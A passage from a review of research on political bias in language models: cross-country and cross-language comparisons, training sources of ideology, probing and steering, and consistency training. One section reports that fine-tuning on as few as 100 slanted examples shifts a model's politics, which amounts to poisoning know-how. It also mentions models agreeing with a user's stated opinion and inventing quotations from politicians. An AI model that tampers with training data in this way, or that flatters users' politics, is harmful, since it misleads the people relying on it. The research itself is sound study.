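Most of the tests so far measure models against American or West European politics. In the audit by Peng and colleagues, for example, the Chinese model InternLM2.5 tied with Claude 3 Sonnet as the most pro-Democratic model. But two models can give similar answers to American questions and describe the Hong Kong protests or the war in Ukraine very differently.

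### What a left-right scale leaves out

A left-right scale does not capture attitudes to the Chinese Communist Party, NATO or Hindu nationalism, although these divide people sharply in some countries. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) propose the contrast between democracy and authoritarianism as a further dimension of political bias in LLMs.

*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral which of two sentences was more plausible, when the sentences differed only in the party or leader they named. In the American pairs, the models chose the Democrats for a positive statement 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. For negative statements, they chose the Democrats 43 times and the Republicans 580 times. In the Indian pairs, they chose the governing BJP most often for both positive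 and negative statements. A scale running from sympathy for one party to sympathy for its rival therefore fits the American answers but not the Indian ones. The models may have picked the BJP because their training text mentions it more than any other Indian party.

Kumar and colleagues report "bias" in more than 91% of answers for every model. They counted any consistent choice as bias and the task required a choice, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. All six models came from Western companies and were prompted in English, so the results don't show whether an Indian model would answer differently.

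### Describing 3,991 political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared models from different countries without choosing a political scale in advance. Their preprint, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, covers 19 models: six American, four Chinese, three Russian, two from Arab countries and four from France, Germany and Israel. The researchers selected 3,991 politically relevant people born after 1850 who had Wikipedia summaries in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

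The researchers first gave the model a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to judge what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for example, rated its description of Snowden as neutral. The first request gave no sign that the answer would be checked for an opinion, so the model had fewer cues to respond as if it were taking a political test.

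To find patterns across thousands of people, Buyl and colleagues gave each person tags from a list of 61, which they adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos. For example, one tag marks support for the European Union and another marks opposition to it. They then averaged the ratings of everyone with the same tag, separately for each model in each language.

The biggest difference, which accounted for 55% of the variation in these averages, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were nearer the progressive end. The next biggest (11%) ran from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several centres of power. The contrasts between languages were mostly what one would expect:

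- In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism.
- In Chinese, they were relatively favourable to supporters of the People's Republic and very negative about its critics.
- In Russian, they were relatively critical of the West.

The regions differed in similar ways. Western models rated advocates of equality and minority groups relatively highly, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively low and differed most from the rest. But the Arab group has only two models, Jais and Silma. All these contrasts are also relative, because the researchers subtracted the overall average for each tag and each group before comparing them. A model from the Arab group could describe human rights campaigners favourably and still get a low relative rating for them if the other models described them more favourably.

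The differences were largest when language and region changed together. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. An American left-right test would probably miss most of these differences.

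One weakness is that each model graded its own descriptions. If two models rate a dissident differently, they may have written different descriptions or graded similar ones by different standards. Having a single judge grade all the descriptions would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Are the creators responsible?

Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, although their paper's title suggests that models have the politics of the people who build them. They do argue that differences in the text available in each language can't fully explain the results, since the developer's region mattered as well as the language of the prompt. They think developers' design choices must also contribute.

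But those choices include which text to collect. A Chinese company that gathers more Chinese web pages will train its model on more text from a censored press, even if nobody at the company considered politics. The regional comparison also doesn't fully hold language constant, because the researchers questioned each model only in the languages it supports, and the mix of languages can differ between regions.

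The paper's title fits comparisons within a country even less well. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Those results match the companies' reputations, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, which would have been hard to predict from the companies' politics. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to supporters of the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to supporters of China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one, in which case the models may reflect their customers' views more than their creators'.

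Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested the claim more directly by comparing base models with the assistants the same companies made from them. If Chinese training text were enough to make a model favour China, a Chinese base model should already do so. They gave seven pairs of small models (four Chinese, two American and one French) descriptions of conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. The model had to pick which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept only the scenarios where most models answered the two questions consistently.

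The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China. The tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, while the French model Mistral preferred Bretherland. Because Qwen's preference extends to an invented country, it can't come only from remembered facts about China. An instruction to be as neutral as possible weakened the preference but didn't remove it.

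The other models support the claim less clearly. After tuning, all three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it, so six of the seven moved towards their maker's side. If each model had moved at random, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur 12.5% of the time. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. The other Chinese models finished near neutral, except 01.AI's Yi, which finished somewhat against China.

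Even Qwen's preference depended on the format. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning before answering, Qwen picked China about as often as the other country, although the underlying probabilities still leaned slightly towards China. Base models may also have preferences that a multiple-choice test can't detect, since Mistral's base model assigned almost no probability to either permitted answer. The experiment also doesn't show that Alibaba wanted a pro-China model, because training for another purpose, such as helpfulness, could have had this side effect.

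Qwen also stands out in a test on newer models. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts about the same imaginary violation of international law, such as a war crime or an invasion, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. Seven open models classified the act, rated its severity and argued for each side. An LLM judge scored how differently each model treated the two versions, from 0 (identically) to 15. All seven were less even-handed about countries in real conflicts or disputes than about fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany.

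The two Qwen 3.5 models scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on real disputes involving China than on other real disputes. The increase was at most 0.55 points for the other models, including MiniMax M2.7, which is also Chinese. Part of Qwen's unevenness came from rejecting the scenario. In 22% of all real disputes, one Qwen model rejected the premise when one country was the aggressor but accepted it when the roles were reversed. The other Qwen model did this in 14%. A user might take this for a factual correction and not notice any political preference.

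These two studies provide better evidence about Alibaba's models than about Chinese models in general. They also seem at odds with the finding that Qwen was friendlier to the West than Baidu's model, but the results could both be right, since the tasks differ and neither conflict study included Baidu. Still, country of origin is too broad a category to predict how a particular model will behave.

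### The same question in different languages

A model can also give different political answers when only the language changes. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used translations of the Political Compass Test covering 50 countries and 33 languages, and found that models' stances on the same statements varied with the language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found significant differences across 14 languages, even with 11 paraphrases of each statement.

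Hirose and Uchida (2025), in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, looked beyond standard political tests. They put 436 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash in Japanese, English, Spanish and French. Some came from lists of debate topics. Others concerned everyday tasks that people might hand to an AI, such as reporting sports results or serving restaurant customers. They asked each question ten times, counting "yes" as 1, "no" as −1 and a neutral answer as 0, and calculated two figures:

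> bias = sum of the ten values / 10
>
> willingness = 1 − (variance of the ten values / largest variance for any question)

The willingness score distinguishes between two ways a model can have a bias of 0. If the model says "yes" five times and "no" five times, its willingness is near 0, but if it gives a neutral answer every time, its willingness is 1.

The table shows the bias on two of the political questions.

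| Question | Model | Japanese | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should national healthcare be completely free? | GPT-4o mini | 1 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Should nuclear power be promoted? | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |

GPT-4o mini would look left-wing on healthcare when asked in French and right-wing when asked in English. When the researchers added to the English question that their own opinion was "yes", the model's bias score rose from −0.8 to 1, meaning that it agreed with them all ten times.

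Across all the questions, each model's answers were most alike in Spanish and French (a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o mini and 0.89 for Gemini) and least alike in Spanish and Japanese (0.58 and 0.75). When Hirose and Uchida averaged the answers over the four languages, the two models leaned the same way on 315 of the 436 questions.

Some of the differences have little to do with opinions. Hirose and Uchida split questions such as "Which is better, A or B?" into two opposite ones. GPT-4o mini often answered "yes" to both in Japanese, and Gemini often answered "no" to both in every language. Their opposite answers on free healthcare in Japanese may partly reflect these tendencies, since that question had no reversed version to cancel them out. The tendencies don't explain why GPT-4o mini gave different answers in English and French, but a difference in translation might. The researchers acknowledge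 they can't separate the effect of a language from small changes of meaning in the translated questions.

### Whether language matters more than the model

With only two models and four languages, it is hard to tell whether country of origin or language makes more difference. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 11 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea. The models wrote roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport.

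For every combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the first two sets apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (like the passages against) to 1 (like the passages in favour). The average is the "neutral point" for that combination. If it is higher in Thai than in Greek, the model's neutral passages are more favourable to the position in Thai, relative to its own arguments for and against.

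A variance decomposition then estimates how much each factor contributes to the differences between scores. If scores changed only when the language changed, for example, language would account for all the variation. In practice, every factor contributes, and so do combinations of factors, such as language and topic when a language makes texts more favourable on one topic but less favourable on another. The table groups these combinations with the language or the model.

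| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of structured variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences within one model, language and topic | 88.0% | not counted |

Language therefore accounts for about five times as much of the structured variation as the choice of model, but structured variation is only 12% of the total. The other 88% is variation among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. It hardly shrank when Amayuelas and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so most of it must come from the ten different prompts they used. Comparing a single Arabic text with a single English one would be a poor way to measure the effect of either language.

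Most of the language effect depends on the topic. For all 11 models, neutral texts on public transport were much closer to the case in favour in Chinese than in Portuguese. On the military, the Portuguese texts were more favourable. No language was consistently more left-wing or more supportive than another, so a developer couldn't correct the problem with one adjustment per language.

The models also shared much of the pattern. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a mean correlation of 0.61. A likely explanation is that they learned similar associations from similar text in each language. But they also received the same translations, produced by Claude Opus 4.7, and a slightly slanted translation would affect all of them in the same way. To test the effect of wording, the researchers compared near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding".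 Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Language had the largest effect, but a second set of translations would show how much of that effect comes from the language rather than the translation.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether a model takes on the values of the people who speak the language of the question. They compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey and found no significant relationship on any of the 11 topics they could match. With only 16 languages, though, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

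Some slants appeared whatever the model's origin. When an LLM judge compared passages that models wrote for and against the same position, it found 14.5% of the pairs uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. In the Chinese models Qwen and Kimi as well as the American ones, the better passage usually favoured gender policies, migration or environmental policies. The exact percentage is uncertain because a second judge found far fewer uneven pairs, but the judges agreed on which topics were most uneven and which side usually had the better passage.

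The small share for the choice of model doesn't contradict the regional differences that Buyl and colleagues found. The neutral point compares a model's neutral writing only with that model's own arguments, so if a Chinese model were more deferential to the state in all three kinds of passage, much of the difference would cancel out. The 14 topics are also general, while the sharpest contrasts between American and Chinese models concerned particular people, such as Hong Kong's opposition politicians.

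## Where does a model's ideology come from, and can it be changed?

A model's politics could come from its pretraining text, from the examples and ratings that developers use in instruction tuning, or from the aims of that tuning. These causes are hard to separate in commercial chatbots because companies rarely publish their training data and usually release only the finished model. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, where researchers can inspect the data, compare a model before and after tuning, or train it further.

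### Pretraining text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested the effect of pretraining text by continuing to pretrain two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They then gave each version the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa can't write answers, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

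Adding left-wing or right-wing text to the training generally moved the models in that direction. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. The versions differed only in the added text, so this is good evidence that training text can cause a political lean. But adding extra partisan text is unlike training on the mixture in an ordinary corpus, and both models are very small by current standards.

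Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined ordinary training data. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents, excluding code and mathematics, from each of six datasets used to train the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They then had two LLMs label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

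| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Instruction tuning (OLMo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
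| Preference data | Instruction tuning (OLMo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, by the widest margin in the tuning data. The exact ratios are uncertain. In a check on news articles, the labelling missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, which would make the ratios too low. But so few documents are political that mislabelling a small share of the neutral ones could distort the ratios in either direction. In a separate count by news outlet, articles from left-wing outlets outnumbered those from right-wing outlets in three of the four pretraining sets.

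The researchers also measured how far the documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. They compared the results with the models' answers to statements from European voting-advice sites. The two matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the tuned versions. Most of the training sets had only a weak tendency on law and order, and so did most of the models. Pythia had the weakest match (0.66, not statistically significant), probably because many of its answers were invalid.

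Ceron and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. The four pretraining sets also resemble one another more closely (an average correlation of 0.96) than the models resemble their own data, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The result is consistent with models inheriting their politics from pretraining text, but a proper test would need two corpora with different politics.

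There is similar evidence from *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which compared models' views on US Supreme Court cases with those in their pretraining data. It found a correlation that Ceron and colleagues describe as strong, but no significant correlation with the data from later training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed two families of open models through saved intermediate versions and found that they picked up most of their social stereotypes early in pretraining, though political positions may not develop the same way.

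### Instruction tuning and preference data

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that base models and the assistants made from them differ in how far left they lean, so pretraining text can't be the whole explanation. They put questions from Pew surveys to nine models and compared the distribution of each model's answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their score, based on the Wasserstein distance, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model chose each option as often as the group did. The table compares a base model from OpenAI with a later one tuned on human feedback.

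| Model | Very conservative Americans | Moderates | Very liberal Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

The base model was about equally close to both ends of the spectrum. The tuned model was further from every group, but its similarity score fell by 0.11 for the very conservative and by only 0.06 for the very liberal. Much of this change was a loss of resemblance to any real group, though researchers often describe it as a shift to the left. The tuned model put nearly all its probability on one answer, even where people within a group disagree. For example, more than 99% of its answers about Joe Biden were approving. The generally liberal models also gave conservative answers about religion. The companies had published little about how they trained these models, so other differences between the two models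 may have contributed to the change.

In RLHF, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. A reward model that scores left-wing answers higher will push the assistant to the left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three public reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view of the same topic. All three models scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

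Human preferences partly reflect the raters' own politics. To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four sets of facts, and deleted the few examples with political content. Eleven of the twelve models still favoured left-wing statements. One possible reason is that false statements and right-wing statements share a feature of style, such as more words like "not". To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on only one of the four sets, so style doesn't explain most of the effect.

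The cause is still unknown. The new models may have learned to associate truth with left-wing views from the pretraining text, in which case training for truth only brought out an existing tendency. However, they preferred the right-wing statements on taxes and the death penalty.

Later comparisons of base and tuned models differ on how much tuning matters. As described earlier, Faulborn and colleagues found base models near the centre and tuned ones to the left. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared two Llama 3.1 models and an OLMo model with their base versions. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on some, such as a question about stay-at-home parenting in both Llama models. In OLMo 3, tuning strengthened a lean the base model already had.

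Part of the disagreement is probably about measurement. Base models answer so erratically that a weak lean is easy to miss. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to every statement, which makes such a lean easier to detect. The two training stages are also less distinct than they used to be. When Bladon and Bent looked for national preferences in seven base models, one from the Chinese company Zhipu behaved so differently from the others that they suspected its pretraining had included instruction-style data.

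Pretraining text probably gives many models a mild left-wing tendency on policy, and tuning probably makes it stronger and more consistent. Tuning can also add a preference that the base model doesn't show, such as the support for China in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

### Whether alignment has to lean left

Hagendorff argues that tuning a model to be harmless and honest necessarily makes it lean left, whatever data developers use. In practice, training for harmlessness means preventing hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are progressive concerns. Developers' guidelines omit values that conservatives tend to weigh more heavily, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Training for honesty means following the best evidence, and denial of climate change and of the benefits of vaccines is more common on the far right. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to lower military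 spending, less inequality and better public health. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff's argument rests on the contestable premise that avoiding harm and respecting evidence favour the left across politics as a whole. People who believe that abortion kills a child, or that lenient sentences lead to more victims of crime, are also trying to prevent harm. Left and right disagree about whether several of the outcomes on his list, such as military spending and inequality, are harmful. He himself mentions that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community and authority. His argument may explain why developers' current idea of harm produces a left-wing lean, but it doesn't establish that every reasonable idea of harm would.

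Even if we accept the developers' idea of harm, most political questions don't force an honest and harmless model to take a side. If asked about raising the top rate of income tax, it can explain what economists have found, what they still dispute and what each side values, without saying anything false or harmful. Hagendorff replies that genuine neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. That argument works when one side denies a well-established fact or wants to strip a group of its rights, but it doesn't apply to a question about tax rates.

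The evidence also only partly fits his argument. He cites the truth-trained reward models, suggesting that they leaned left because they accepted the scientific consensus on issues such as climate. But those models leaned further left on labour unions than on climate change, and they leaned right on taxes. He also thinks political bias seems to enter during tuning, but OLMo 3 already had its lean before then. Neither harmlessness nor honesty explains a tuned model's preference for China.

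### How few slanted examples it takes

Some developers, and people who tamper with training data, may want to change a model's politics. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested how easily they could do so. The researchers collected about 6,000 questions on six topics, including immigration, race and science, and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then retrained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, each time on roughly 1,000 answers from one side about one topic. GPT-4 labelled the political leaning of the retrained models' answers on all six topics, and the researchers averaged the labels into a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

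The models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including some absent from the training examples. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. The researchers had removed training questions that touched on more than one topic, so direct overlap is unlikely to explain this. Training may have led the models to imitate the kind of person who would write the example answers, including on other topics.

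Fine-tuning on 100 examples was often enough to shift a model's ideology, even on topics the examples didn't cover. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, its scores on the economy and race came close to −1 (negative scores lean left). Training on 100 right-leaning answers moved it well to the right on the same two topics, but hardly at all on immigration. The model also shifted substantially when they mixed 1,000 slanted answers into a general instruction set of 52,000, about 2% of the total. The general set alone moved Llama 2 somewhat to the left, so developers could give a model a political lean without intending to.

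Ordinary users would probably see smaller shifts than these. The paper's template for producing answers instructed the model to write from a distinct political perspective (left, right or neutral) and state its position clearly. A model retrained on 1,000 right-wing answers will naturally choose that perspective when told to pick one. As a check, the researchers also gave the retrained models the Political Compass Test, and the scores moved in the expected directions.

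Later studies confirm that retraining can shift a model's political leaning, but they do not show that it always does. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, credit Rozado with showing that light retraining can shift models to arbitrary points on the political spectrum. According to Ceron and colleagues, Stammbach and colleagues (2024) achieved only a slight shift away from the left in their work on Swiss politics. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that changing a model's leaning in one language also changes it in others, much as the effects of training on one topic had spread to other topics. By contrast, the analysis of about 3,000 Political Compass runs mentioned earlier found that the type of dataset used for further training had no significant effect.

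### Finding a political scale inside the model

All the methods so far measure a model's ideology from its output. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) studied the activations of attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

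They used linear probes. A probe is a formula that predicts something about a text from the activations the text produces, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

> predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the activations of one head and the w's are the weights. Researchers choose the weights that work best on examples with known scores, then test the formula on new examples. If such a simple formula predicts well, the activations must contain the information in an easily readable form.

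Kim and colleagues prompted three models to produce a statement by each of 552 American lawmakers and trained the probes to predict the lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores. These scores, which political scientists calculate from recorded votes, run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers fitted the probes to half of the lawmakers and tested them on the other half. In each model, the best attention head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation was only about 0.15. Most of the accurate heads were in the middle layers.

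Since the prompts contained little except a name, the models might have memorised the scores. The researchers therefore applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts for reports from 400 news outlets such as Fox News. The predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.80 for Llama 2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. Memorising the lawmakers' scores can't explain that, so the probes must have found something closer to a general American left-right scale. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for several narrower political concepts, which were also accurate from the middle layers onwards.

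None of this shows the model's own political leaning. A model needs information about Elizabeth Warren's politics to write a plausible statement by her, and it needs different information to imitate Rand Paul. A probe that separates the two has found what the model has learned about politicians. A model can contain that information without favoring either politician's views, just as a political encyclopedia can.

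In one of the paper's examples, Mistral wrote an essay with arguments for and against immigration. The probe's reading followed the view the text was presenting at that moment, liberal during the supporters' arguments and conservative during the opponents'. Averaging the readings over many essays may not give the model's default stance, because the average can conflict with the model's ordinary statements. Probe readings across policy issues suggested a possible conservative skew in Mistral, but GPT-4o placed Mistral's ordinary policy statements on the liberal side.

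### Steering the output

Researchers can also use a probe to change what a model writes. They add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model is producing text:

> new activations = old activations + α × s × weights

The number α sets the direction and strength of the push, and s adjusts for how much the head's activations normally vary. For example, an invented head might have only two activations, 0.5 and 1.5, with weights of 0.6 and −0.2. Its predicted score is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0. If α × s is 1, the activations become 1.1 and 1.3, and the predicted score rises to 0.4, which is more conservative.

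Kim and colleagues applied this to between 16 and 96 heads at once and had the models write 1,134 short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement. In an earlier check, its ratings had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. A stronger push to the right produced more conservative text, but if the researchers pushed too hard, the text stopped making sense. When they changed at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The method worked best on immigration and abortion.

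Steering shows that the scale affects the text a model produces, which a probe alone can't establish. But it doesn't reveal the model's default stance, because a model that can write from both sides will do so when steered, just as it does when a prompt assigns it a role.

A newer experiment, reported in *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), supports that interpretation. Tam trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The best probe she used for steering ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When she asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64% of the time. She then steered the model as it completed unfinished sentences. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when steered left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

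Tam also removed the partisan part of the activations. Some completions became neutral, including a description of Bernie Sanders, but others still took sides. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be a step back for patient care, which leans right, and that repealing Obamacare would lead to a public health crisis, which leans left. The default stance must therefore also depend on other parts of the model, or the later layers must rebuild what she removed.

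Steering made the model invent quotations and attribute them to real politicians, such as the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. In one case it also had the wrong effect, when steering to the right produced a list of medical organisations opposed to the repeal of Obamacare. Tam interprets her results as evidence that the model adapts its answers to the user's inferred politics. Other studies have found such adaptation, but hers used politicians' tweets and changed the activations directly, without varying the user.

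Nadeem and colleagues used steering to reduce the political lean of two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, in several languages. The direction that separates left from right in the activations can differ between languages, so they first rotated each language's direction to line up with the English one. They then pushed the answers towards the centre, more strongly when the model was confident. Both models scored closer to zero on the Political Compass Test, with a larger shift for DeepSeek, and lost little fluency. However, random answers would also score near zero, and a fluency check wouldn't detect them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that a simpler method can move answers towards other ideological positions in several languages.

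### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, tried to remove a lean through training, targeting unequal treatment rather than a position on a scale. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request. When asked for the same about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements. The difference between the two answers is a kind of slant, even though neither states a political position.

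The researchers built 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked for arguments for and against each. An LLM judge scored the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing are alike within a pair. Helpfulness consistency measures how fully each answer does what the user asked. Despite its name, it is an average over individual answers, so a model that helped only one side could get the same score as one that partly helped both.

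They then trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, they rewarded only helpfulness. For each topic in the other half, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the reward was highest when Qwen's answer fell midway between them. A model can easily look balanced by hedging or refusing, so they multiplied this reward by a second one for helpfulness, which gave balanced but useless answers no reward.

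| Measure | Before training | After training | Best of the other models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The results in the first two rows partly reflect the model learning the judges' criteria, since training and evaluation used the same list of manipulative techniques. Phan and colleagues reduced this problem by using GPT-5.5 as the judge for the evaluation, after training with Gemini. The third row is better evidence of a general change, because Anthropic wrote that test separately, with quite different prompts. However, a sentiment score of 61.5% still leaves a lot of unequal treatment.

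Instructions alone were less effective. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published system prompt on political even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

The training treats the midpoint between two answers written by Gemini as neutral. If Gemini's left-leaning answers are mild and its right-leaning ones extreme, the model will learn a midpoint that is too far to the right. The topics are also mainly American, and every exchange is one prompt and one reply.

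The results are evidence against Hagendorff's claim that a left-wing lean is unavoidable, because the model became both more even-handed and more helpful. They don't refute it, since the paper doesn't report whether the model became less honest or more willing to write harmful text. A model trained this way should criticise Islam as readily as Christianity. Phan and colleagues consider this fair, but a developer who wants to protect religious minorities might consider it harmful.

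## Do models adopt the ideology of the documents they retrieve?

Unlike training and steering, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model itself unchanged. A retriever adds documents to the prompt, and those documents can have their own slant. In March 2026, Salari and colleagues argued that research on ideology had focused on models working alone and had rarely studied RAG.

Two studies from 2025 had already filled a small part of this gap. Taeyoun Kim and colleagues measured political bias in RAG, focusing on the search step. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov put arguments about controversial issues into the prompts of nine models and recorded whether the models changed sides. Both studies examined the positions expressed in the answers, while Salari and colleagues looked for ideology as discourse analysts understand it, as a pattern of language.

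### How the method finds a discourse

Salari and colleagues collected about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022 and divided them into two groups. The "controversial" group has 116 articles promoting treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, often combined with the antibiotic azithromycin. The "endorsed" group has 991 articles in line with international health standards, on subjects ranging from how the virus spreads to well-supported treatments.

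They then applied Lexical Multidimensional Analysis, which has five steps:

1. Keywords. Software reduces each word to its dictionary form, keeps the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and finds the words that are unusually frequent in one group compared with the other. This gave 553 keywords for the controversial articles and 1,345 for the endorsed ones.
2. Word pairs. The software finds words that tend to occur within four words of a keyword, such as "mechanical" near "ventilation". The researchers kept the 500 strongest pairs from each group.
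3. Correlations. For each article, they recorded which of the 1,000 pairs it contained. They then calculated how strongly the presence of each pair correlated with the presence of every other.
4. Factor analysis. This statistical method looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could account for all those correlations. Each pair gets a loading, a positive or negative number that shows how closely it is tied to the factor.
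5. Interpretation. An expert reads the articles with the most extreme scores on each factor and gives each end a label. A labelled factor is called a dimension.

An article's score on a factor depends on which pairs it contains. In a case study of social media posts, Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan count the items in a text that load positively on a factor and subtract the number that load negatively. By that rule, an article with twelve positive pairs and three negative pairs would score 9.

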